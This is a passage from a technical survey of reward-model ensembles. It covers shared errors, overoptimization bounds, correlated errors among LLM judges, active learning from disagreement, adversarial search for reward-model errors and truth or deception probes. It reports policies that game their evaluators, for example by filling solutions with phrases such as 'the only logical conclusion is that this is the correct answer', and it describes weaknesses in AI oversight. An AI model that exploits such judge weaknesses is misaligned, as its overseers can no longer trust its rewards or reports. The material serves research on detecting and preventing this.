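| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
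| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of members would leave a variance of 0.8 and an effective number of 1.25.

In each row, the variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement add up to 1, the variance of a single member's error. Disagreement therefore equals the error variance that averaging removes, and does not measure how much remains. For example, five members with no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 0.2 would also have an expected disagreement of 0.16, but the variance of their mean's error would be 0.04 instead of 0.84.

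### The identification limit

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal a shared error. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses to a prompt.
2. Suppose that true quality is q + h instead of q.
3. Suppose that every member's error is eⱼ − h instead of eⱼ.
4. Each score is then (q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ, exactly as before.

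The scores are identical in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is too, including their mean, minimum, variance and correlations. But the shared error differs by h, which can be arbitrarily large. Requiring h to average zero only keeps the errors centred.

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble scores list-formatted answers two points higher. The models may be right because people find those answers better, or people may find them no better and every model overrates them by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so training more models on the same comparisons or scoring more responses wouldn't distinguish between them. That requires finding out what people think of the lists.

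The only other way to overcome this limit is to assume something about the errors. For example, the CARE method models hidden causes that several judges share, and can recover quality without labels if its assumptions about those causes hold. The members' scores alone aren't enough to show that these assumptions hold.

### How searching increases the error

Even if the mean's error averages zero over all responses, it is usually positive for the response that best-of-n selects, because a positive error helps a response to win. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected error of the selected response, leaving aside any constant offset, is at most

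√(2v ln n),

where v is the variance of the mean's error if that error follows a bell curve.

To derive this, let z be the mean's error on one response, and assume that the average of e^(λz) is at most e^(λ²v/2) for every λ. The exponential of the largest of n errors can't exceed the sum of all n exponentials, so the average of the largest error is at most (ln n)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ to √(2 ln n / v) minimizes this and gives the bound.

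With v = 0.84, the bound is 2.16 for n = 16 and 3.41 for n = 1,000. With v = 0.36, it is 1.41 and 2.23. The bound grows slowly, reaching twice its n = 16 value only at n = 65,536. The developer may not choose the best of the n responses, but the expected loss in quality is at most twice the bound, because a worse response can win only if its error exceeds the best response's error by at least the difference in quality.

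These results depend on the errors being sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve. A small variance doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trick that makes every member overrate it by 50 points. The trick adds only 0.25 to the variance of the errors, but a search through 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of finding it.

The bound holds even when responses aren't independent, and later responses can depend on earlier scores if the errors remain sub-Gaussian given everything seen so far. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail in policy training. The bound is also only an upper limit. The largest of n independent Gaussian errors grows at this rate, but the selected response's error may not.

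They simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, with 50,000 prompts each. No average exceeded its bound. The selected response's error reached at most 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality reached at most 12% of its bound. They drew the errors from the distribution that the theory assumes, so the simulation checks the algebra and the code but provides little evidence about real reward models.

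The simulation couldn't have produced overoptimization either. When quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, a higher mean score always means higher expected quality, so searching further helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality (as their gold model measured it) eventually fell, so at least one of these conditions must not have held.

### External anchors

To find an error that all members share, we need a measure of quality that doesn't come from them, such as a person's judgement, a check against a known answer, or a test that runs the code. This external anchor usually has its own error, η. When we subtract the anchor's score from each member's score, every member's apparent error changes by −η, which looks exactly like shared error. This shift adds the variance of η to the variance of the mean's error and leaves the disagreement among members unchanged.

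Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can solve this problem. Write ē for the error of the ensemble's mean, and η₁ and η₂ for the errors of the anchors. Subtract each anchor from the mean and multiply the results:

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂.

If the anchors' errors average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with ē, the last three terms average zero, leaving the variance of ē. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, using one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while using two anchors gave 0.623.

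Two such anchors are hard to find. If both overrate lists as much as the ensemble members do, the error cancels in both subtractions and the calculation doesn't detect it. Afrin and Shihab tried a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model as anchors. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. That is practical for mathematics, but open-ended answers, where lists and length matter most, usually have no exact check.

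They also used two anchors to derive a guarantee on the selected response's error. On a real mathematics task with 80 pairs of responses, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was no tighter than the range of the scores. A useful guarantee would have required roughly 100,000 pairs.

An anchor can also be part of training. Rentschler and Roberts tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* after finding that using four judges did not stop accuracy from falling late in training. A policy trained only against its own evaluations had filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". With four judges, the policy found similar templates that most of them accepted.

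One remedy was to insert the correct answer into some of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. So few may be enough partly because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". If an evaluator recognizes that an answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9, compared with almost zero for a confident "Yes". This experiment used one evaluator instead of four, and questions with a single correct number.

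### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also audited five reward models (three DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral). In one audit, two small language models each wrote up to 32 responses to 200 test prompts, and a separate Llama-based reward model served as the anchor. An ensemble of four reward models had an effective number of only about 1.5.

Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the ensemble still reduced the amount by which the selected response was overrated, by about a third for one writer and almost half for the other. The loss of quality relative to the best available response fell by only 10% and 16%. These figures compare one ensemble with one model. They also rely on a single learned anchor. Noise in the anchor would make the effective number look too low, and errors the anchor shares with the ensemble would make that number look too high.

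The other audit used school mathematics problems, where an exact check decides whether a solution is right. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. On 120 test problems, selecting by the mean score of all five reward models gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time, compared with about 7.2% for the average single reward model. The 95% interval for this gain is 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution to select. Using the minimum score, a penalty on uncertainty, or CARE did not do clearly better than using the mean. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so the audit had few correct solutions with which to compare the methods.

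### Shared errors across model families

Developers could build an ensemble's members on language models from different companies to try to make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much such models differ. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right.

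On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA:

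CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For two models that give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or 0.644. If they agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.30. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend.

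They also had nine language models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This suggests that reward models built on the same sort of language model as the policy may overlook the mistakes the policy is most likely to make.

Some apparent shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the same answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the errors as models become more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in 15 models' rough estimates of numerical quantities. An audit found 5.5% of the reference answers doubtful, but removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. Different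 models' errors had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 on the measures least sensitive to extreme values, and errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family.

### Effective votes in panels of judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number to general language models acting as judges. Nine judges from seven families labelled 1,000 MNLI sentence pairs, and Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18.

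The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses much as a reward model does, the effective number of independent judges was 1.99.

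The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges all came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Ambiguous sentences account for some of the correlation, since the majority label reflects only one reasonable reading of them. But the effective number was still 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label.

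Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

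The effective number can still make an ensemble look safer than it is, because it uses only the average correlation between pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.46 in a pool of 15 models. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicted that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3% (16 of 480). Restricting the pool to one model per provider didn't remove the gap.

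### When extra members are worth the cost

Averaging still reduces the errors that members don't share, and disagreement shows how much it helps. If members disagree widely about the policy's responses after the developer has removed the offsets between their scores, averaging removes a lot of error. This is probably why Coste and colleagues saw large gains with small reward models and noisy labels. The developer should measure disagreement on responses from the optimised policy, not on the original comparisons.

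The bell-curve model from the simulation gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of v, the expected quality of the best-of-n choice is proportional to 1/√(1 + v). Compared with a single reward model with an error variance of 1, an ensemble of five raises expected quality by about 4% if the correlation is 0.8 and by 21% if it is 0.2. Either ensemble takes roughly five times as much compute to train and run as the single model. At a correlation of 0.8, the extra compute would probably be more useful elsewhere, for example in training and running one larger reward model.

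Most of the benefit of an ensemble also comes from its first few members. The nine judges in Kohli's panel were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and five of them were enough to reach 90% of that number. Halving the correlation between judges would have raised it to 3.5, far more than adding a tenth judge could.

Mixing strong and weak models may lower the correlation between their errors more than mixing models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of six frontier judges on RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.44, but pairs of a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07. At 0.07, the variance formula for two members implies that averaging a strong judge with a weaker one beats the strong judge alone if the standard deviation of the weaker judge's errors is less than about 1.7 times the strong judge's.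 At 0.44, the limit is about 1.3 times. A weak judge can therefore be worth adding when it makes different mistakes, but a very inaccurate one makes an equal-weight average worse.

Developers need to check an ensemble against new human judgments, whichever reward models it contains. If a policy starts answering half its questions with lists, a developer can rewrite some of the lists as ordinary prose and ask people which version they prefer. A few hundred of these comparisons would test directly whether the reward models share a bias towards lists. Adding another reward model trained on the old comparisons might not reveal the bias, because the new model might have it too.

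## Using disagreement between reward models to decide what to ask people

New human judgments can reveal errors that every reward model shares, but they are slow to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person over four years of full-time work. Developers therefore want to ask only about the comparisons a reward model will learn the most from, an approach called active learning. One of its oldest rules, query by committee, is to pick the examples on which several models disagree.

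This rule uses disagreement between reward models to choose which responses people should label, instead of to penalize the policy. A label can resolve the uncertainty about a response, while a penalty only steers the policy away from it.

### Open questions and divided opinions

An ensemble's prediction of which of two responses people prefer may be uncertain because its training data doesn't settle the question, or because people are divided. More data could remove the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, which is about which hypothesis is right. The second kind, called aleatoric, comes from variation in the labels and remains even when the right hypothesis is known.

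Entropy can separate the two. If a model gives probability p to "people prefer the first response", the entropy of the answer in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. For an ensemble, let p̄ be the average of the members' probabilities. Then

epistemic uncertainty = H(p̄) − average of the members' entropies.

H(p̄) is the total uncertainty, and the average of the members' entropies is the aleatoric part. The table applies this to ensembles of two.

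| Members' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic (disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 bit | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The epistemic part also equals the information one answer is expected to give about which member is right. Suppose the two members that predict 0.95 and 0.05 are equally credible, and a person then prefers the first response. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first member is right rises from 50% to 95%, and the uncertainty about which is right falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. If both members predict 0.5, the person's answer leaves them equally credible.

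The reward models in an ensemble can agree on a comparison that evenly splits people. If they have learned about the split, they all predict a 0.5 probability that people prefer the first response. A rule that selects comparisons by total uncertainty can't distinguish this case from one where the models disagree, so it would request labels for both.

Label noise can also produce disagreement. Suppose people are evenly split on some kind of comparison, and each member learns from a different sample of ten labels. By chance, one sample may contain seven votes for the first kind of response and another only three, so those members would predict probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. More labels would bring their predictions closer together, so it is correct for the formula to count this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but the developer would learn only that people are split.

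### The negative result of 2022

Gleave and Irving tested whether selecting training examples by disagreement yields better examples than selecting them at random. They fine-tuned reward models with 417 million parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed in their output layer and in a random reweighting of the data. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 random comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, chose one, and revealed its human label. It repeated this until it had 4,096 labels.

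They compared four ways of choosing:

- at random;
- by total uncertainty, taking the comparison on which the predicted probability was closest to 0.5;
- by the variance of the members' probabilities;
- by Thompson sampling, which picks one member at random and takes the comparison that this member scores highest.

Over five training runs, none of the other rules did significantly better than random choice.

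To find out why, they replaced the human annotators with a reward model trained on the full dataset and drew labels from its probabilities. Because the aleatoric uncertainty was then known exactly, they could measure each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities. The rank correlation between this error and the members' variance rose from 0.25 with 3 members to at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Variance was therefore a weak guide to where the ensemble was wrong, even though its averaged probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions of 70% came true about 70% of the time.

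Gleave and Irving attribute the weak correlation to shared pretraining, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this view. Gleave and Irving also extrapolate that thousands of ensemble members might be enough, which seems optimistic if all the members inherit the same errors.

Total uncertainty probably failed for another reason. The level of agreement among people varies a lot between pairs of summaries, and Gleave and Irving think that this aleatoric part of the uncertainty often outweighs the epistemic part. Their result comes from a single task and a fixed pool of summaries, in which most comparisons may have been about equally informative. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that a similar variance rule helped in about three quarters of simulated robotics and Atari tasks, so the value of disagreement seems to vary with the task.

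### Which uncertainty estimates are better

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways for a reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. The first is an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model. The second is an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters. The third runs the model 20 times, each time with a random part of the network switched off (dropout), and measures how much the score changes. The fourth is a single linear layer with a probability distribution over its weights.

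Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, and so an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. A good method should be confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. The ranking score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them, and α is 0.2. If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and gets 20 wrong, 2 of them confidently, it scores 40/84 − 2/36, or 0.42.

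The linear layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small networks on one of the three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general model. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

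All four methods were reasonably well calibrated. Calibration is a weak test of the intervals because it only penalises bounds that the true frequency crosses. An interval wide enough to cover every possibility would pass. The ranking score is more demanding, since such an interval would score zero. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out active learning and policy training, so it doesn't show whether a higher-ranked method would choose better questions.

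### Choosing pairs with a clear winner

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) directly tested the choice of questions in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For every prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model estimated each response's score and uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two responses to compare. A language model judged the pair in place of a person, and the ensemble learned from the result before the next batch.

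The InfoMax rule picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities, so it is close to selecting by disagreement. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly be far better than the other. Suppose response P scores 3 ± 0.2, Q scores −1 ± 0.3 and R scores 1 ± 2. The probability that people prefer R to Q could be from 43% to 99%, so InfoMax picks that pair. DeltaUCB picks P and Q, where the probability that people prefer P is between 97% and 99%. Another rule, DRTS, draws plausible scores at random from the ensemble's estimates and pairs a response that scores highest with one that scores lowest.

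Melikidze and colleagues trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset. They also fine-tuned a language model on each dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Fine-tuned model, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
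|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. For reward models it beat random choice by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues require to treat a difference as significant. Of the newer experiments, this one is most similar to Gleave and Irving's, and its results agree with theirs.

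DRTS and DeltaUCB worked much better. In fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either method gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Both methods use the ensemble's uncertainty to look for pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality, rather than for open questions. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the methods' success to the clearer training signal from such pairs, but a person would often find it obvious which response is better. The last row of the table shows an extreme version of this approach, in which the larger Qwen model's response is always assumed to be better and no judge is used. This rule gave the highest fine-tuning average, mostly because of one benchmark, but was the worst of these rules for training a reward model.

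### Asking only where the ensemble disagrees

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement to decide who supplies the label. If the ensemble disagrees about a prompt, an oracle (here a fixed reward model that plays the part of the human annotators) judges a pair of responses. If the ensemble mostly agrees, it labels a pair itself. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
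2. Each of the ensemble's 20 members votes for its favourite response to each prompt.
3. AERO computes the entropy of the votes for each prompt.
4. A standard thresholding method divides the batch into prompts with high and low entropy.
5. For a high-entropy prompt, AERO takes the favourite of one randomly chosen member, pairs it with the response on which the members' score differences vary most, and asks the oracle.
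6. For a low-entropy prompt, it takes the pair about which the ensemble is most confident and uses the ensemble's own label.
7. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the ensemble learns only from the oracle's.

Votes don't record how strong a preference is. Ten members who slightly prefer one response and ten who slightly prefer the other produce the same vote entropy as they would if all twenty were certain. AERO therefore also uses the aleatoric term of the entropy split, which is the members' average entropy, and drops any pair for which it exceeds 0.87 bits. In the table above, it would drop the pairs with members at 0.5 and 0.5 or at 0.7 and 0.3, and keep the pair with members at 0.95 and 0.05.

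Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO, which queries the oracle on every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the final policy's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 model, after correcting for length. The number of oracle labels is in brackets.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
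| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO roughly matched or beat SEA with about a third fewer labels. But writing 20 responses per prompt and running the ensemble took about 160 GPU hours on the smallest model, compared with 67 for online DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter policies were hard to distinguish from each other or from the policy before training.

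To isolate the contribution of disagreement, Singhal and colleagues ran a control that sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. With the smallest model, AERO had a higher average win rate than the control at every number of labels and did better overall in all three pairs of runs. The exact threshold mattered less, since sending as few as 15% of prompts to the oracle gave similar win rates per round in single runs.

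They also compared the ensemble's labels with the oracle's on 6,381 pairs that AERO had not sent to the oracle, and 76.4% matched. Almost a quarter were therefore wrong by the oracle's standard, even though the ensemble members mostly agreed about each prompt and AERO had chosen the pair they were most confident about.

### Whether newer results overturn the old one

AERO's setting differs from Gleave and Irving's in several ways. They chose comparisons from a fixed pool of old summaries, while AERO selects from responses that the current policy has just written. They measured the reward model's accuracy, while AERO is judged by the quality of the policy. The comparisons they skipped were left out of training, but AERO still trains on the prompts it doesn't send to the oracle. Most importantly, their labels came from people, while AERO's oracle always gives the same answer to the same question,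 which removes the label noise that Gleave and Irving partly blamed for their result. This may also explain why removing AERO's filter for ambiguous pairs made only a small difference, since the oracle gave a definite answer even for those pairs.

The negative result therefore still holds in its own setting, and AERO shows that disagreement can help in another. Other recent work doesn't settle whether it helps more generally. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that, in online DPO with the same number of labels, random choice was hard to beat with a rule based on the policy's uncertainty and the gap between rewards. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) repeats its comparison with random sampling over 50 random seeds, far more than the three to five in the studies above, but it again uses reward models to judge how well the trained reward models choose among eight responses.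 An experiment like AERO's with human annotators would be more informative, because people get tired, misread responses and differ in their judgments.

### Searching for comparisons that cause disagreement

Methods that select from existing responses can find only the disagreements those responses cause. Other methods train a language model to write new responses that reward models disagree on.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to maximise the disagreement between two reward models while keeping the score from one of them, the target, high. The target should overrate the resulting responses, since the other model scores them lower. A larger reward model, standing in for human judgment, checks whether it does. They report that Adv-RM's attacks succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 1% to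 8% for responses from a policy simply trained against the reward model for three times the usual number of steps. They also used the method to attack three of the best reward models on a public leaderboard, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Adversarial training then adds successful attacks to the training data. The success rate measures how easily the search finds errors, not how many of them retraining corrects.

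Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, set up the search as a game between two language models. The Leader writes a response y to a prompt x. The Follower sees both and writes an alternative y′. The game's objective is

min over Leader, max over Follower, of the average of Var(x, y, y′),

where Var is the variance of an ensemble's probabilities that people prefer y to y′. The Follower tries to make the ensemble disagree and the Leader tries to prevent it. This is called a Stackelberg game because one player moves first and the other responds.

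KL penalties keep both players close to their initial policies. With a penalty of weight τ, the Follower's best strategy is to multiply each response's initial probability by e^(Var/τ) and rescale. If τ is 0.05, a response that causes a variance of 0.1 becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to one that causes none. Because the Leader's responses change during training, it is harder for the Follower to learn to exploit their peculiarities. A Follower trained against unchanging responses followed instructions less accurately on a standard benchmark.

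The ensemble had five members, each trained on a separate set of prompts, and a language model supplied the preference labels. Formenti and colleagues first tested whether variance predicts error on comparisons that the ensemble hadn't seen. The ensemble was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the highest. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.670, which is better than chance but moderate, much like Gleave and Irving's weak correlation.

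They then trained the two players and compared them with the same models before training. They set the variance threshold so that 10% of the untrained pair's comparisons exceeded it.

| Share of comparisons | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Above the variance threshold | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Ensemble wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Above the threshold and ensemble wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |

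Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong. But this counts errors per comparison generated, and the main expense is human labels. The share of flagged comparisons that were errors fell from about 44% before training (4.4% divided by 10.0%) to 29.7% after. A developer with a fixed number of labels would therefore have found more errors by generating many comparisons with the untrained models and asking people about the most disputed tenth. The game may still find errors that ordinary sampling would miss, such as those that a policy would reach after long optimisation. Formenti and colleagues did not test this, or whether correcting the errors makes the ensemble more reliable.

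### What to do with a flagged comparison

All these methods respond to disagreement by asking people for a label. This works well when the reward models are each confident but contradict each other, because one answer is then strong evidence against some of them. A label is less useful when people themselves are divided, and an ordinary reward model can't represent that division. It learns equal scores for two nearly identical responses, and also for two very different responses that each appeal to half the public, because the preference probability is 0.5 in both cases.

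Some reward models therefore predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. *RewardUQ* puts distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2024, in this group. In the version with bell curves, the model predicts a mean r and a variance s² for each response, and the probability that people prefer A to B is the average of

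σ(r(A) − r(B) + ε),

where ε is random noise with variance s²(A) + s²(B). Larger variances pull this probability towards 0.5. With a lead of two points, A wins 88% of comparisons if there is no noise but only about 68% if the noise has a variance of 16. A response that some people love and others dislike will have unusually close contests with many other responses, and the model can fit this pattern by giving it a large variance. The variance then predicts where annotators will diverge, even if every member of an ensemble predicts the same value.

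Asking several people about the same pair is a more direct test. Five people will be unanimous about 77% of the time if each has a 95% chance of preferring the same response, but only about 6% of the time if opinion is evenly split. Active learning usually collects one label for each of many pairs, and a single label can't show whether people agree about a pair.

When people disagree, the instructions may be the cause. Gleave and Irving point out that a good summary must leave things out, and that deciding what matters most to the reader is a value judgment. If the instructions don't say who the reader is, one annotator may reward brevity and another completeness. Adding a sentence about the intended reader might resolve the disagreement, while collecting more labels would only measure it more precisely.

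Instructions can also be at fault when annotators agree. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied each article's opening sentences. Ziegler and colleagues thought that annotators under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was quick to check. Reward models trained on those labels would probably share the bias, so disagreement between them would not reveal it.

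Some splits reflect real differences in what people want, and no instruction will remove them. How to handle them depends on what a preference probability means. It can stand for the share of annotators who prefer a response, in which case a probability of 0.5 may mean that the public is divided, and training a policy towards either side would misrepresent it. Formenti and colleagues argue that the probability should instead stand for how confident a single decision-maker is, in which case someone with the authority to decide can settle the case. Until someone does, the developer can abstain by leaving the pair out of training. AERO does this automatically, and trained on about 5.5% fewer pairs. But the policy may still have to answer the prompt, and leaving out the pair gives it no guidance on how.

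People also need to check some of the unflagged comparisons, to catch errors that the reward models share. AERO's check of the ensemble's own labels suggests sending people a random sample of the comparisons that the ensemble would otherwise label itself. With a sample of 200, a developer could estimate an error rate of 24% to within about six percentage points.

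## Several probes for truth in one model

Each reward model in an ensemble needs its own training run. Probes take far less compute because they only read activations that a language model already computes, so researchers can train hundreds of probes for the same concept on one model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a probe on every layer with each of seven fitting methods, which gives 224 truth probes per dataset for a model with 32 layers.

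The fitting method matters because it determines how the probe weights each activation. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true statements and uses the result as the probe's weights. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the labels most probable. Suppose two activations are each one point higher on average for true statements, but one of them also varies widely for unrelated reasons. Difference-in-means gives both the same weight, while logistic regression gives most of the weight to the steadier one.

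The training data can matter a great deal too. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 deception probes on different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC on a fixed set of test examples. An engineer can also change which token's activations the probe reads, or the labels it is trained on.

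### Contrast-consistent search

Some probes learn without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for cases where people can't judge whether a model's answers are true. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The steps are as follows:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these texts x⁺ and x⁻.
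2. Record the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" text, subtract the average over all "Yes" texts, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference between the two words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability p that the text is true.
4. Answer "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

The probe minimises the average over all questions of

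[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. If p is 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the loss is 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25. A probe that gives every text the same probability does best with 0.4, for a loss of 0.2.

A confident probe has zero loss whether it gets every question right or every question wrong, so Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true". Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after balancing them between the two options. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering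 model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. A disagreement detector would have used all ten.

### Twenty probes at right angles

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) looked for other probes that CCS could have returned. Roger trained CCS repeatedly and required each new probe's direction (its list of weights) to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. Combinations of these directions often worked well too, so choosing the right one would take much more than a few extra labels.

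Even untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the test labels determine the direction of their scale, as they do for the CCS probes. The CCS probes did clearly better, but some had a loss above 0.2 on new questions, worse than the constant guess. They often gave both answers high probabilities or both low ones.

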